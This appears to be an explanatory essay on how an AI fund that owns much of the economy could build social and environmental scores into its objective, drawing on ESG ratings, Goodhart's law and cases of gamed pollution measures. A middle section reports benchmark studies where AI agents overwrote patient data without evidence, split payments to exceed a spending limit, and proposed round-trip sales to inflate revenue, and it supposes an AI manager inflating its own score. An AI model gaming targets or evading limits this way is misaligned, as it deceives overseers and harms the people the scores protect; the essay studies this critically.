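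The test can't detect an error that affects all the raters in the same way. The researchers treat this as a rare special case, and for accidental errors it probably is. A shared error is more plausible when a company publishes a flattering report for every rater to read.

The correction would change what a fund buys. When the researchers sorted companies by corrected scores instead of MSCI's own, roughly half of the companies in the top and bottom fifths moved out of them. An AI manager that built its own composite score could easily do worse than a plain average of the existing scores. One standard technique, principal component analysis, gives the most weight to the scores that vary the most, and in the researchers' simulations those were the noisiest.

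### How hard can the fund push?

With bell-curve errors, it always helps to be choosier. The top tenth averages 1.29 in true performance, and the top hundredth would average 1.96.

A few enormous errors would change that. Suppose 1,000 companies have accurate emissions scores, except for ten that entered tonnes in a column meant for kilograms and so look a thousand times cleaner than they are. A fund that buys the 100 companies with the best scores gets 90 clean ones and the ten with errors, whose true performance is random. Together, the 100 average about 1.6 in true performance. A fund that buys the best ten gets only the companies with errors, which average 0.

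El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a general version of this. Under a bell curve, harder selection keeps helping a little. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, harder selection can make the true result worse. They offer a rough rule for such cases, in which c is the correlation between score and truth:

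smallest safe fraction to select = √(1 / c² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% could be harmful. At 0.73, that threshold rises to 92%, so a fund could safely reject only the worst 8%. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the truth, but the size of the largest errors still determines the outcome.

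The same danger exists when engineers train an AI system to maximise a score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if very large errors are common enough, a system can reach any score without becoming more useful. The scoring models they examined seemed free of such errors, but they warn that future models may have them.

Published ESG ratings mostly avoid the problem because a scale from 0 to 10 rules out enormous scores. But the scale doesn't limit the harm a company can do, so a mining company rated 8 could still have a dam that is about to fail.

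Luck is also just one of the ways a target can go wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, and each could happen to a fund:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The top tenth scores 1.76 but truly averages 1.29 |
| Extremal | The usual link between score and truth breaks down at extreme values | Few injuries usually mean a safe mine, but none in ten years may mean that nobody reports them |
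| Causal | The manager's own intervention breaks the link between score and truth | Well-run companies tend to have ethics committees, so the fund orders every company to set one up |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the score | A company writes a policy as soon as the rater starts to count it |

Averaging and noise correction help with regressional failures. They do little about adversarial ones, where the errors are no accident.

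### What will a company do for one more point?

A simple model shows how much of a rise in scores is real when companies can fake some of it. A company can raise its score by *a* points through real effort, such as safer machines, and by *g* points through cosmetic effort, such as a policy that nobody reads. Each additional point costs more than the one before:

profit = w × (a + g) − k_a × a² / 2 − k_g × g² / 2

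Here w is what the company earns per point, whether through a higher share price or a bonus. The constants k_a and k_g measure how expensive each kind of effort is.

The company adds real effort until the next bit costs as much as it earns. That cost is k_a × a, so it stops when k_a × a = w. The same reasoning applies to cosmetic effort, which gives:

a = w / k_a and g = w / k_g

If real effort costs four times as much, with k_a = 4 and k_g = 1, then a reward of w = 1 produces 0.25 points of real improvement and 1 point of cosmetic improvement. Doubling the reward produces 0.5 and 2. Either way, 80% of the gain is cosmetic, because the mixture depends only on the two costs:

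cosmetic share = k_a / (k_a + k_g)

So a larger w does buy more real improvement in this model, but it also buys four times as much of the other kind.

Cosmetic effort also costs money. If each real point is worth 1 to the citizens, then at w = 1 they get an improvement worth 0.25, while the company spends 0.125 on real effort and 0.5 on cosmetic effort. If the citizens own the company, they are worse off than if nobody had rewarded the score. The best reward is the value of a real point multiplied by the real share of the gain, which here is 0.2. A reward above 0.4 does more harm than good.

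Gaming also makes the score unreliable for choosing companies. Suppose a second company has the same cost of real effort but is worse at paperwork, with k_g = 4. At w = 1 it gains 0.25 real points and 0.25 cosmetic ones, so its score rises by 0.5, while the first company's rises by 1.25. Both have made the same real improvement, but the fund will prefer the first company because it is better at writing reports.

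The 80% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the ratio of the costs. The mix can also change if companies run out of cosmetic points. If cosmetic effort can add at most 1 point, a reward of w = 4 produces 1 real point and 1 cosmetic point, so half of the gain is real. This is the best argument for a large w, but it holds only if the rater offers few cosmetic points and doesn't add more.

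### The work that nobody scores

In this model, a company can do more real work and more cosmetic work at the same time. In practice, managers have limited hours, so time spent on one task is taken from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that rewarding an easily measured task more strongly can therefore do damage, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

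Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills. The teacher spends more time on those and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. If the tests measure basic skills exactly, the best reward is:

reward = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × effort it loses)

The last term is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each unit of effort added to the measured one. Suppose an hour spent reducing recorded injuries is worth 10 and takes 0.6 hours away from handling neighbours' complaints, which nobody scores. If an hour on complaints is worth 12, the best reward is 10 − 12 × 0.6 = 2.8, instead of the full 10. If an hour on complaints is worth 20, the best reward is −2, so the fund would do better to offer no reward for fewer injuries than a positive one.

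In another of their examples, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder works with care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom get this result by assuming that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that limit, don't mind how they divide their time.

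That assumption fails for an AI manager that literally maximises R + wS. With w at zero, it would ignore injuries and complaints except where they affect the return, rather than divide its attention sensibly between them. The usual economic remedy for a bad measure is to stop rewarding it and rely on people's good sense, but that can work here only if something besides the objective guides the manager.

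They also suggest splitting the job between two workers. One does the tasks that are easy to measure, with pay tied closely to results, and the other does the rest for more or less fixed pay. In a fund, human trustees could look after whatever S leaves out, though they would need enough power to overrule the manager.

### Would one standard score be better?

*The Signal in the Noise* argues against governments imposing a single official score to end the disagreement between raters, because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could learn to manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. With a single score, though, companies would know what to aim for and investors could compare them easily.

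The model of real and cosmetic effort supports this argument if each rater has a different weak spot. Suppose there are six raters, and a company's reward depends on their average score. A safer machine raises all six scores, but a trick that fools one rater raises the average by only a sixth of the increase in that rater's score. The company then does less of each trick, and the cosmetic part of the gain in its average score falls from w / k_g to w / (6 × k_g). With the same costs as before, the cosmetic share drops from 80% to 40%.

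Using six raters protects the fund only if each trick fools just one of them. If a glossy report impresses all six, the share goes back to 80%. It therefore matters more that the raters use different data sources than that they are different companies.

Because ratings are close to weighted averages, a single score also sets exact exchange rates between unrelated things. Berg, Jay and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ employees. Its average would stay at 40 if it treated women worse and LGBTQ+ employees a little better, which most people would find unacceptable. They add that one could calculate how much more carbon a company could emit without lowering its score if it put one more woman on its board. Few human managers would bother to calculate this, but an AI manager that maximises the score would do it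 for every pair of items at every company.

A good argument for standardisation, though, is that common data make gaming easier to see. If every company counts injuries in the same way, an outsider can compare a mine's figures with those of similar mines and with hospital records. A mine that reports half as many injuries as similar mines but sends as many people to hospital will stand out. When each company chooses its own definition, it can always blame the gap on differences in definition.

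The two positions are compatible if governments standardise the facts that companies report and leave the scoring open, as Berg, Jay and colleagues recommend. Common reporting rules would still give companies the same figures to polish, so the rules help most where someone can check those figures against a source the company doesn't control.

A very large AI fund can't fully follow this advice, because it needs one S. If it owns most of the economy, its S becomes the standard score in practice, even if a dozen raters remain in business.

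### When the manager owns the companies

Nobody has run such a fund, so we can only infer its behaviour from simple models and from tests of current AI systems. The biggest change is that the investor would also benefit from gaming. An ordinary investor who is fooled by a company would want to know. An AI manager that maximises R + wS gains w from every extra point, real or cosmetic, and correcting an inflated score would lower its total. The company and the fund that owns it would therefore both benefit from the inflated score, at the citizens' expense.

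The manager would also control the people who produce the data. It would appoint the boards, which appoint the executives, who decide how to count injuries. Manheim and Garrabrant call the extreme case metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher who changes pupils' grades so that the pupils look better educated.

Ownership would also make cosmetic effort cheaper. An AI manager could draft one excellent human rights policy and have 2,000 companies adopt it within a week. If that cut the cost of cosmetic effort to a tenth (k_g = 0.1) while k_a stayed at 4, the cosmetic share would rise from 80% to about 98%. The manager could also lower k_a by spreading real improvements, such as the safest mine's procedures, but retraining miners takes much longer than copying a document.

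This can happen even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A system that searches thousands of actions for the cheapest ways to raise S will tend to find cosmetic ones because they cost less. To avoid them, it would need a way to tell cosmetic actions from substantive ones, which S doesn't provide.

### How AI systems have treated their targets

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when AI systems train hard against an imperfect score. It left out active manipulation of the score, which was reasonable at the time because the systems weren't capable enough for it. Tests of newer systems have since produced many examples of such manipulation.

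*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI models in 40 simulated workplaces, each with a performance target that was hard to reach within the rules. Individual models broke the rules in between 0% and 62.8% of runs, and nine of the 12 did so in at least a quarter. In one scenario, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial but found only 30. Another 25 had test results just above the limit. The model decided, without evidence, that these results were data entry errors and overwrote them with ones that qualified. An AI manager could similarly improve a mine's safety record by overwriting unfavourable data without evidence that it was wrong.

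The researchers deliberately built loopholes into some of the workplaces, and they say their figures aren't estimates of how often this happens in real use. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had no violations in 80 runs, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. But newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors. Their violation rates were higher in four product families and lower in five.

Ignorance may explain some cases but not all, because models often recognised afterwards that what they had done was unethical. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents that work in groups, describes a test with a $40 quarterly limit on compensation, in which each agent could approve up to $20 by itself. The agents exceeded the limit in 48 of 60 trials, and in 47 of those they used several payments that were each within the rules. An agent explicitly acknowledged the limit only once. Stronger pressure to hit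 targets led to more compensation but no improvement in service.

A fund made up of thousands of companies could go wrong in the same way. Each company might make a permissible change to how it classifies accidents, and together the changes could make S meaningless, even though an auditor would not object to any one of them.

Ownership also removes the independent firms that might refuse to help game a score. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had AI models run six competing firms in a simulated coffee trade, and in one experiment gave two rival roasters the same revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal when it ran the rival, while other models often accepted. The scheme needed both firms to agree, but a fund that owned both could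 instruct them to take part.

Outside investors provide a similar check today. They share information, sell shares in companies they distrust, and ask awkward questions. One potential client, for example, asked why Vanguard's ethical fund held fossil fuel bonds. If one fund owned nearly everything, few other investors would be left to profit from proving its scores wrong. Workers, neighbours, journalists and researchers would still have reasons to complain, but the fund wouldn't depend on their money.

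### Where the harm can still go

Owning most of the economy does remove one way to game the score. A company can now improve its score by selling a polluting plant to an outsider, but a fund that owns nearly every possible buyer would usually still own the plant after the sale.

The manager could still exploit the way the fund calculates its average. Suppose one company is worth $90 billion and another $10 billion, and both score 5. The manager moves the large company's dirtiest plants to the small one, and their scores change to 7 and 2. Ignoring the value of the plants, the weighted average rises from 5 to 6.5, although the plants pollute as much as before. Using the portfolio's total pollution instead of an average of company scores would prevent this.

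It is harder to stop the fund from shifting pollution abroad. The fund could close a steelworks at home and let its carmakers import steel from a dirtier foreign works that it doesn't own. Pollution inside the portfolio would fall, but global pollution might rise. Counting suppliers' emissions would help, but data providers have to estimate those figures more often than any others.

People would be least protected from harms that S doesn't cover. If S includes injuries but not exhaustion, the manager has a reason to prevent accidents but no reason to prevent twelve-hour shifts, unless tired workers cost the fund money or get hurt. Today those workers can look for a better employer, but if one fund owned most of the employers, their next job would probably have the same shifts.

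## Would measuring outcomes directly solve the problem?

Instead of relying on ratings, a fund could measure outcomes such as tonnes of pollution, injuries per worker or wages. Companies would then get no credit for a written policy, so the easiest cosmetic changes would no longer help them. AI systems could do much of the measuring by reading sensor data, satellite images and accounts for every company the fund owns.

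This would be an improvement. But companies and governments have gamed physical measures too, sometimes without falsifying a single reading.

### Making waste in order to destroy it

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a United Nations scheme that gave projects in developing countries credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Buyers in richer countries could use the credits to meet their emission limits. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an equivalent amount of another gas.

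Some of the biggest sellers were factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant. The process also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that the CDM treated as 11,700 times as harmful to the climate as carbon dioxide. A factory therefore earned 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed, and those credits could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. It produces 200 tonnes of HFC-23 if it keeps waste low and 300 tonnes if it doesn't. At 11,700 credits a tonne and €10 a credit, destroying the extra 100 tonnes earns the factory €11.7 million. The factory destroys all the gas either way, so its own emissions don't change. But the buyers of the extra credits are allowed to emit another 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

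The CDM tried to prevent this by capping both the HCFC-22 output that counted and the ratio of waste to product. The caps didn't remove the incentive to produce waste up to the limit. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits. A request to change the rules, published by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2010), described the same pattern. Another campaign group, EIA (2010), reported that output at many plants matched the amounts eligible for credits.

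These sources all rely on data the plants submitted to the CDM, so they aren't independent evidence. Still, the chemistry of HCFC-22 doesn't depend on whether credits are available, so it's hard to find an innocent reason for waste to fall when the credits stop.

Something similar happened in Russia under a related scheme, according to Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015). Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports their finding that waste gases increased dramatically at two plants between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Four Russian plants received an estimated 28 to 33 million excess credits from 2011 onwards.

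The total damage from the CDM projects is less certain, because the caps also meant that plants destroyed some HFC-23 without earning credits. These uncredited cuts may have roughly cancelled out the excess credits.

The scheme would have failed even if every tonne had been reported accurately, because it paid for destroying gas rather than for keeping the air clean. An AI fund would have the same problem if its S rewarded reductions in pollution. The manager could let pollution rise at a factory one year and earn points for cleaning it up the next. Scoring the amount that reaches the air each year would prevent this way of gaming the score.

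### Clean on test days

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the polluter knows when it is being taken. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software detected signs of a laboratory test, such as a fixed pattern of speeds and little steering. It ran the exhaust controls fully during tests and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. University researchers had helped to expose the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

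American cities have also had cleaner air on monitored days, though the effect was far smaller. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied monitors that measure particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so pollution should be the same on all six days unless somebody responds to the monitoring schedule. The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared where a six-day monitor closed, and there was no gap around monitors that ran every day or those that measured toxic chemicals with no legal limit.

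The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was largest when it could affect whether a county met the annual limit of 15 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. It exceeded 7% when the county's particle level had been above that limit in the previous month, and it was close to zero when the air had been good. If a county's true level were 16 and its monitored days were 7% cleaner, the official figure would be about 14.9, just under the limit.

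Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because they face penalties when a county fails and can ask many polluters to cut back at once. They were 10% more likely to start a public pollution warning, which urges people to drive less, on a monitoring day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings suggest that local governments were involved but don't explain the whole gap.

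Monitoring every day would prevent this, and it isn't expensive. By an old EPA estimate, a site costs about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so upgrading roughly 600 sites would add about $12 million a year. Monitoring every third day may achieve much of the benefit, since Zou found no significant gap overall at sites on that schedule.

A daily monitoring schedule helps only if the monitor stays on. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) tested whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. A monitor in Jersey City recorded a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar gaps. Treating a missing reading as a bad one would remove the incentive to switch a monitor off, but it would also penalize governments whose monitors really break down.

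### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that better measurement can cut pollution comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment.

Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year, for which auditors visit three times to measure air and water pollution. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

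The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
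- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more.

The remaining 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were under each system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the reported readings were also suspiciously close to the limit:

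| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

A figure just under the limit makes a plant look legal without attracting attention. If plants had really been keeping their pollution just under the limit to save money, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors can't explain the change, because the same audit firms reported differently under the two systems. The 39% in the table suggests that the improvement wasn't complete.

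About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. As a rough illustration, one common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants without further treatment, with a standard deviation of 203, so a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would bring it to about 130, still more than four times the limit of 30.

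The cuts came mainly from the dirtiest plants, where the regulator's penalties were harshest, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated reduction also depends heavily on a few extreme readings. It falls from 0.21 to 0.14 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest values. They argue against capping because the plants with those readings had long records of heavy pollution, which seems reasonable.

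The researchers can't say which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. The bonus formula also averaged each auditor's errors across pollutants, so overstating one pollutant could offset understating another. Auditors might not have had time to discover this in a small, two-year scheme.

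Random assignment and outside payment matter more for the AI fund than they did in Gujarat. If the fund owns the factories and hires their inspectors, it has the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat plant, but across the whole economy. A public body outside the fund's control would have to pick the auditors, pay them and arrange the back-checks. Somebody would also have to act on the results. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so the owners had good reason to fear honest reports.

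### Automatic monitors and satellites

Automatic monitors give people fewer chances to change a reading. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* found that reported levels of coarse particles in Chinese cities rose by 35% when monitoring became automatic. The earlier figures had almost certainly been too low, since the air didn't suddenly get that much worse.

Better data can also lead to cleaner air. *Informed Enforcement* found that after China introduced air pollution monitors, officials took more and better-targeted action against local firms, and total pollution fell.

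But people still have to run the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, examines Chinese cities where an outside firm operates the monitoring stations. Some cities signed other contracts with the firm that ran their stations, and recorded pollution dropped noticeably around the same time. A reform led to more of these contracts where officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older. It's hard to see why age would matter if the cities only wanted the firm's services. Satellite data could help show whether the air improved or only the readings did.

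Satellite data are harder to manipulate than readings from ground monitors, but they are much less detailed. Zou's data came from a satellite that passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured the whole column of air above squares 10 kilometres wide. Such data can show that a city's official figures look odd, but not which of two neighbouring factories caused a problem, or what either emits at night. They are therefore more useful as a check on ground monitors than as a replacement for them.

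### Can AI tell who is under-reporting?

An AI system could compare a company's claims with other data and flag those that look too good. Bose and Bouraoui (2026), in *The Price of Greenwashing*, a preprint not yet through peer review, try this for large American companies. Their model predicts a company's emissions from five financial figures, including its size, profitability and investment. If the company reports less than the model predicts, it gets a divergence score:

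divergence = (predicted emissions − reported emissions) / margin of error

A company gets a score of 0 if it reports more than predicted. The researchers treat a positive score as a sign of deception, and 59.6% of companies scored above 0.

The model isn't accurate enough to support that. On companies it hadn't seen, its predictions were off by 13.4 million tonnes on average. That is only slightly better than guessing zero for every company in the training data, which would be off by an average of 15.6 million tonnes because that is how much those companies emitted on average.

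For large companies, the margin of error is 271 million tonnes. If the model predicts 40 million and a company reports 10 million, the divergence is 30 / 271, or about 0.11. The company counts as divergent even though its report is well inside the margin, as even a report of zero would be.

A positive score for 59.6% of companies is also roughly what one would expect if they were all honest. Any prediction will be too high for some companies and too low for others, and a few enormous polluters can pull predictions up for the rest. The model has no direct information about what a company makes, so an insurer and a cement maker with similar accounts get the same prediction. The insurer may then look dishonest, as may a cement maker that has really cut its emissions.

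The deeper problem is that the model was trained and tested on emissions that companies had reported to the EPA, the same figures it is supposed to judge. If every company under-reported by a third, the model would learn to predict figures that were a third too low and would not flag the under-reporting.

Bose and Bouraoui also found that companies with higher divergence scores later had lower market values and profits, and they conclude that investors punish deception. But a high score mostly shows that a company emits less than its accounts would suggest, which can happen for many ordinary reasons. A persuasive test would need independent measurements of emissions, like those the engineers took in Gujarat. Researchers could then calculate how many honest companies the model wrongly flags and how many dishonest ones it misses.

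### Scores from language models

Language models can read documents that don't fit in a table, such as accident reports and court records. But if a model gives the same company a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday, the fund may trade for no reason. The fund can easily measure this variation by having the model score the same documents many times, and can reduce it by averaging the scores. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 16 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 / √16 = 0.2.

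But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it overrates companies with well-written policies, it will do so in all 16 runs, and the average will be just as wrong. Shared error limits the value of averaging several raters in the same way. Agreement with existing ESG ratings is also a poor check, because a model can match a rating by copying its faults. The noisy scores from Truvalue Labs' algorithms aren't encouraging, but that technology predates today's language models, so the scores are weak evidence of how these models would do.

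Companies also change how they write when they expect software to read it. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) used SEC download records to estimate how often software rather than people read a company's filings. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process.

They also changed their wording. In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words than other companies did, but they didn't cut back in the same way on words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary counted as negative. If business had been going better, both kinds of word should have become rarer.

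The study covers financial filings rather than sustainability reports, but the lesson probably carries over. A company might learn that a fund's model marks it down for "spill" and write "unplanned release" instead. A good language model would mark down both phrases, but companies could test thousands of versions on similar models until they found wording that scored well. An AI manager that owned the companies could do the same for them. AI is therefore likely to be most useful when it reads sensor data, hospital records and other information that the company didn't write.

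### Harm at the suppliers

Even an accurate count at a company's own factories misses what happens at its suppliers. *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (Arthur and Machado, 2026) proposes scores that include suppliers. It gives each company a harm score from 0 to 100 and then combines the scores of the company's suppliers.

Suppose a phone maker has three direct suppliers with harm scores of 10, 20 and 90, and the one scoring 90 is a mine. Their average score is 40. If the phone maker instead buys the mine's metal through a wholesaler that scores 10, the average falls to about 13, even though the metal still comes from the same mine.

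A score based on the worst supplier in the chain is harder to game. With no discount for distance, the mine still counts as 90 after the phone maker adds a middleman. If each extra step halves the harm counted, the mine counts as 45, so the phone maker gains a lot by adding one. But a worst-supplier score gives the phone maker no reason to improve any supplier except the worst.

Tonnes have an advantage over scores here because one can add them up. If mining the metal in the phones caused 1,000 tonnes of emissions, that figure doesn't change when the metal passes through a wholesaler. But most supply-chain figures are estimates, so the total may not be very accurate.

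### What doesn't come in tonnes

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. Social outcomes rarely have a unit like that, and even the obvious units can mislead.

A company can raise its average wage by dismissing low-paid workers. For example, a company might employ eight cleaners at €20,000 a year and two managers at €60,000, for an average of €28,000. If it dismisses four cleaners and hires a contractor to do their work for less, the average rises to about €33,000, although nobody got a raise and four people lost their jobs. Following the same workers over time, including those who leave, would show what happened, but it would require far more data than an average.

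Complaints are even harder to interpret. Suppose a warehouse has 40 cases of bullying a year and workers report a tenth of them, which makes 4 complaints. A new manager halves the bullying and convinces workers that it's safe to speak up, so they report half of the 20 cases and complaints rise to 10. A fund that counted complaints would lower the warehouse's score even though it had become a better place to work. The easiest way for the manager to bring the number back down would be to make workers afraid to report bullying.

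Dignity at work can't be measured from the outside. Two workers may earn the same wage and have the same accident record, even though only one of them can go to the toilet without asking. The workers themselves are the best source, and a fund could survey them. It could draw on Gujarat's design by using outsiders who choose workers at random, interview them away from work and take no money from the employer.

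That would deal with the crudest pressure but not all of it. Workers may still give high marks because they think a bad score will close their factory, or low marks because they hope for a raise. Ratings also depend on what people are used to. Someone who has never had a say in their shifts may rate a bad job 7, while someone with a good job and higher standards rates it 6, and it's hard to tell from those scores who is better off.

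When a community is harmed, the fund must also decide whose answer counts. If a mining company moves a village, the fund can count the new houses and the compensation paid. Some villagers may be pleased with both. Others may have lost a burial ground or neighbours they relied on, and the amount the first group accepts doesn't measure that loss. Averaging the villagers' answers would hide the disagreement.

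A fund could respond by counting only the outcomes it can measure well, but the manager would then have reason to sacrifice everything else, as in the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks. If S consisted of injuries, wages and emissions, an AI manager could fit every warehouse with cameras that track each worker's movements and correct them through an earpiece. Injuries might well fall, and the time saved might even allow higher wages. S would then go up even if the workers hated the system.

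A survey question about surveillance would help in this case, but only once someone had thought to add it. Meanwhile, the manager would be looking for savings in whatever the survey still left out. The people wearing the earpieces would be best placed to notice, and they would need a way to object that didn't depend on S.

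## How could social and environmental terms be written into an AI fund's objective?

A legislature could write social and environmental terms into the AI fund's objective in at least six ways, which the table compares on four questions. The answers about ratings, monitors and exclusions draw on what companies and investors have done, but those about a manager that owns most firms are extrapolation.

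| Design | What does it measure? | Who produces the data? | How could it improve without real gain? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weight on one rating | Mostly risk to the company, if the rating is like MSCI's | A private rater, largely from company reports | New policies, better reports, a change of method | Researchers, often years later |
| Several raters | Whatever the raters agree on, including shared mistakes | Raters who read much the same reports | A report that impresses all of them | A rater with its own source of data |
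| Priced outcomes | A few harms, such as tonnes of carbon | Monitors, hospitals, auditors | Moving the harm outside the count | Neighbours, and whoever adds up the national total |
| Return only | Profit under existing law | Accountants | Weaker laws, higher prices | Voters and competition authorities |
| Exclusions by an outside body | Whether a company crosses a line | The body's own investigators | Reorganising a company to fall just below the line | The body, journalists, campaigners |
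| Measures reported but not rewarded | Whatever the legislature asks about | Public statisticians and auditors | Under-reporting, once people act on the figures | Trustees and the public |

### A weight on one rating

The quickest design to set up would add a published rating, multiplied by a weight w, to the return R, but the fund would inherit all the faults of the rater it chose. With a rating like MSCI's, the added term would mostly reward protection against financial risk, which R already does.

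One advantage of a weight over the minimum scores that many ESG funds use is that small score changes lead to fewer sales. If a fund accepts only companies that score at least 5, it must sell a company that slips from 5.1 to 4.9. With w = 0.5, the same slip counts like a loss of 0.1 percentage points of annual return, which is rarely worth a sale. *Green fees* (2026) found that stricter score thresholds make it more expensive to keep a portfolio compliant, and trading costs depend heavily on which rater the investor picks.

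### Several raters, or a rule that they must agree

A fund could instead require several raters to approve of a company before buying its shares. Lohmann, Möllenhoff and Lehner (2026), in *ESG Rating Disagreement and the Size of the Investable Universe*, tested such rules with six raters' scores for listed US companies from 2003 to 2022. At least half of the companies got both a favourable and an unfavourable rating in the same year. Requiring two raters to place a company above the median left about a third of the candidates, and requiring all six left barely 10%.

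Simple statistics gives similar numbers. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of raters correlates at 0.5, then:

share of companies that all n raters place above the median = 1 / (n + 1)

The share of companies that pass is a third with two raters and a seventh, or 14%, with six. If the raters agreed perfectly, half of the companies would pass no matter how many raters the fund used. Disagreement among raters, rather than bad conduct, therefore explains why so few companies pass the stricter rules.

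The companies that pass aren't necessarily the best ones either. A company that all six raters place slightly above the median passes, while one that five raters rank first fails if the sixth places it just below the median. The second case may be fairly common, because Christensen and colleagues found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* that raters disagree more about companies with high or low average ratings than about those in the middle.

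Peña, Desender and Guo (2026) found that raters also disagree more about environmental performance in high-emission industries. A consensus rule would therefore probably remove more steelmakers than software firms, even if every rater compared companies only with their peers. But high-emission industries are where an investor could help cut emissions the most.

An AI fund that owned most of the economy couldn't use such a filter anyway, since it would have to find buyers for nine-tenths of its companies. It would have to combine the ratings into a score instead. Suppose five raters read a warehouse company's sustainability report and give the company 7, while a sixth interviews the workers and gives it 2. The average is about 6.2, the median is 7 and the lowest score is 2. Only taking the lowest score gives the interviews much weight. But then one rater's mistake could determine a company's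 score, and the manager would concentrate on pleasing whichever rater was harshest.

A customer this large could also push raters to agree with each other, which Azarmsa and Shapiro warn can leave investors with less information.

### A few outcomes with a price on each

The legislature could drop ratings and put a price on a handful of measured harms:

objective = profit − price of carbon × tonnes − price of an injury × injuries

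Suppose a cement maker could cut its emissions by 500,000 tonnes a year with a cleaner kiln that costs $80 million a year. At an illustrative carbon price of $200 a tonne, the cut is worth $100 million, so the manager orders the kiln. At $150 a tonne, the cut is worth only $75 million, so the manager keeps the old one. The prices serve the same purpose as w, but voters can debate the cost of a tonne of carbon more easily than the value of a rating point.

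The price the fund puts on a harm must allow for taxes that companies already pay on it. If a tonne of carbon does $200 of harm and is taxed at $60, profits already reflect $60 of the harm, so the fund should charge only the remaining $140.

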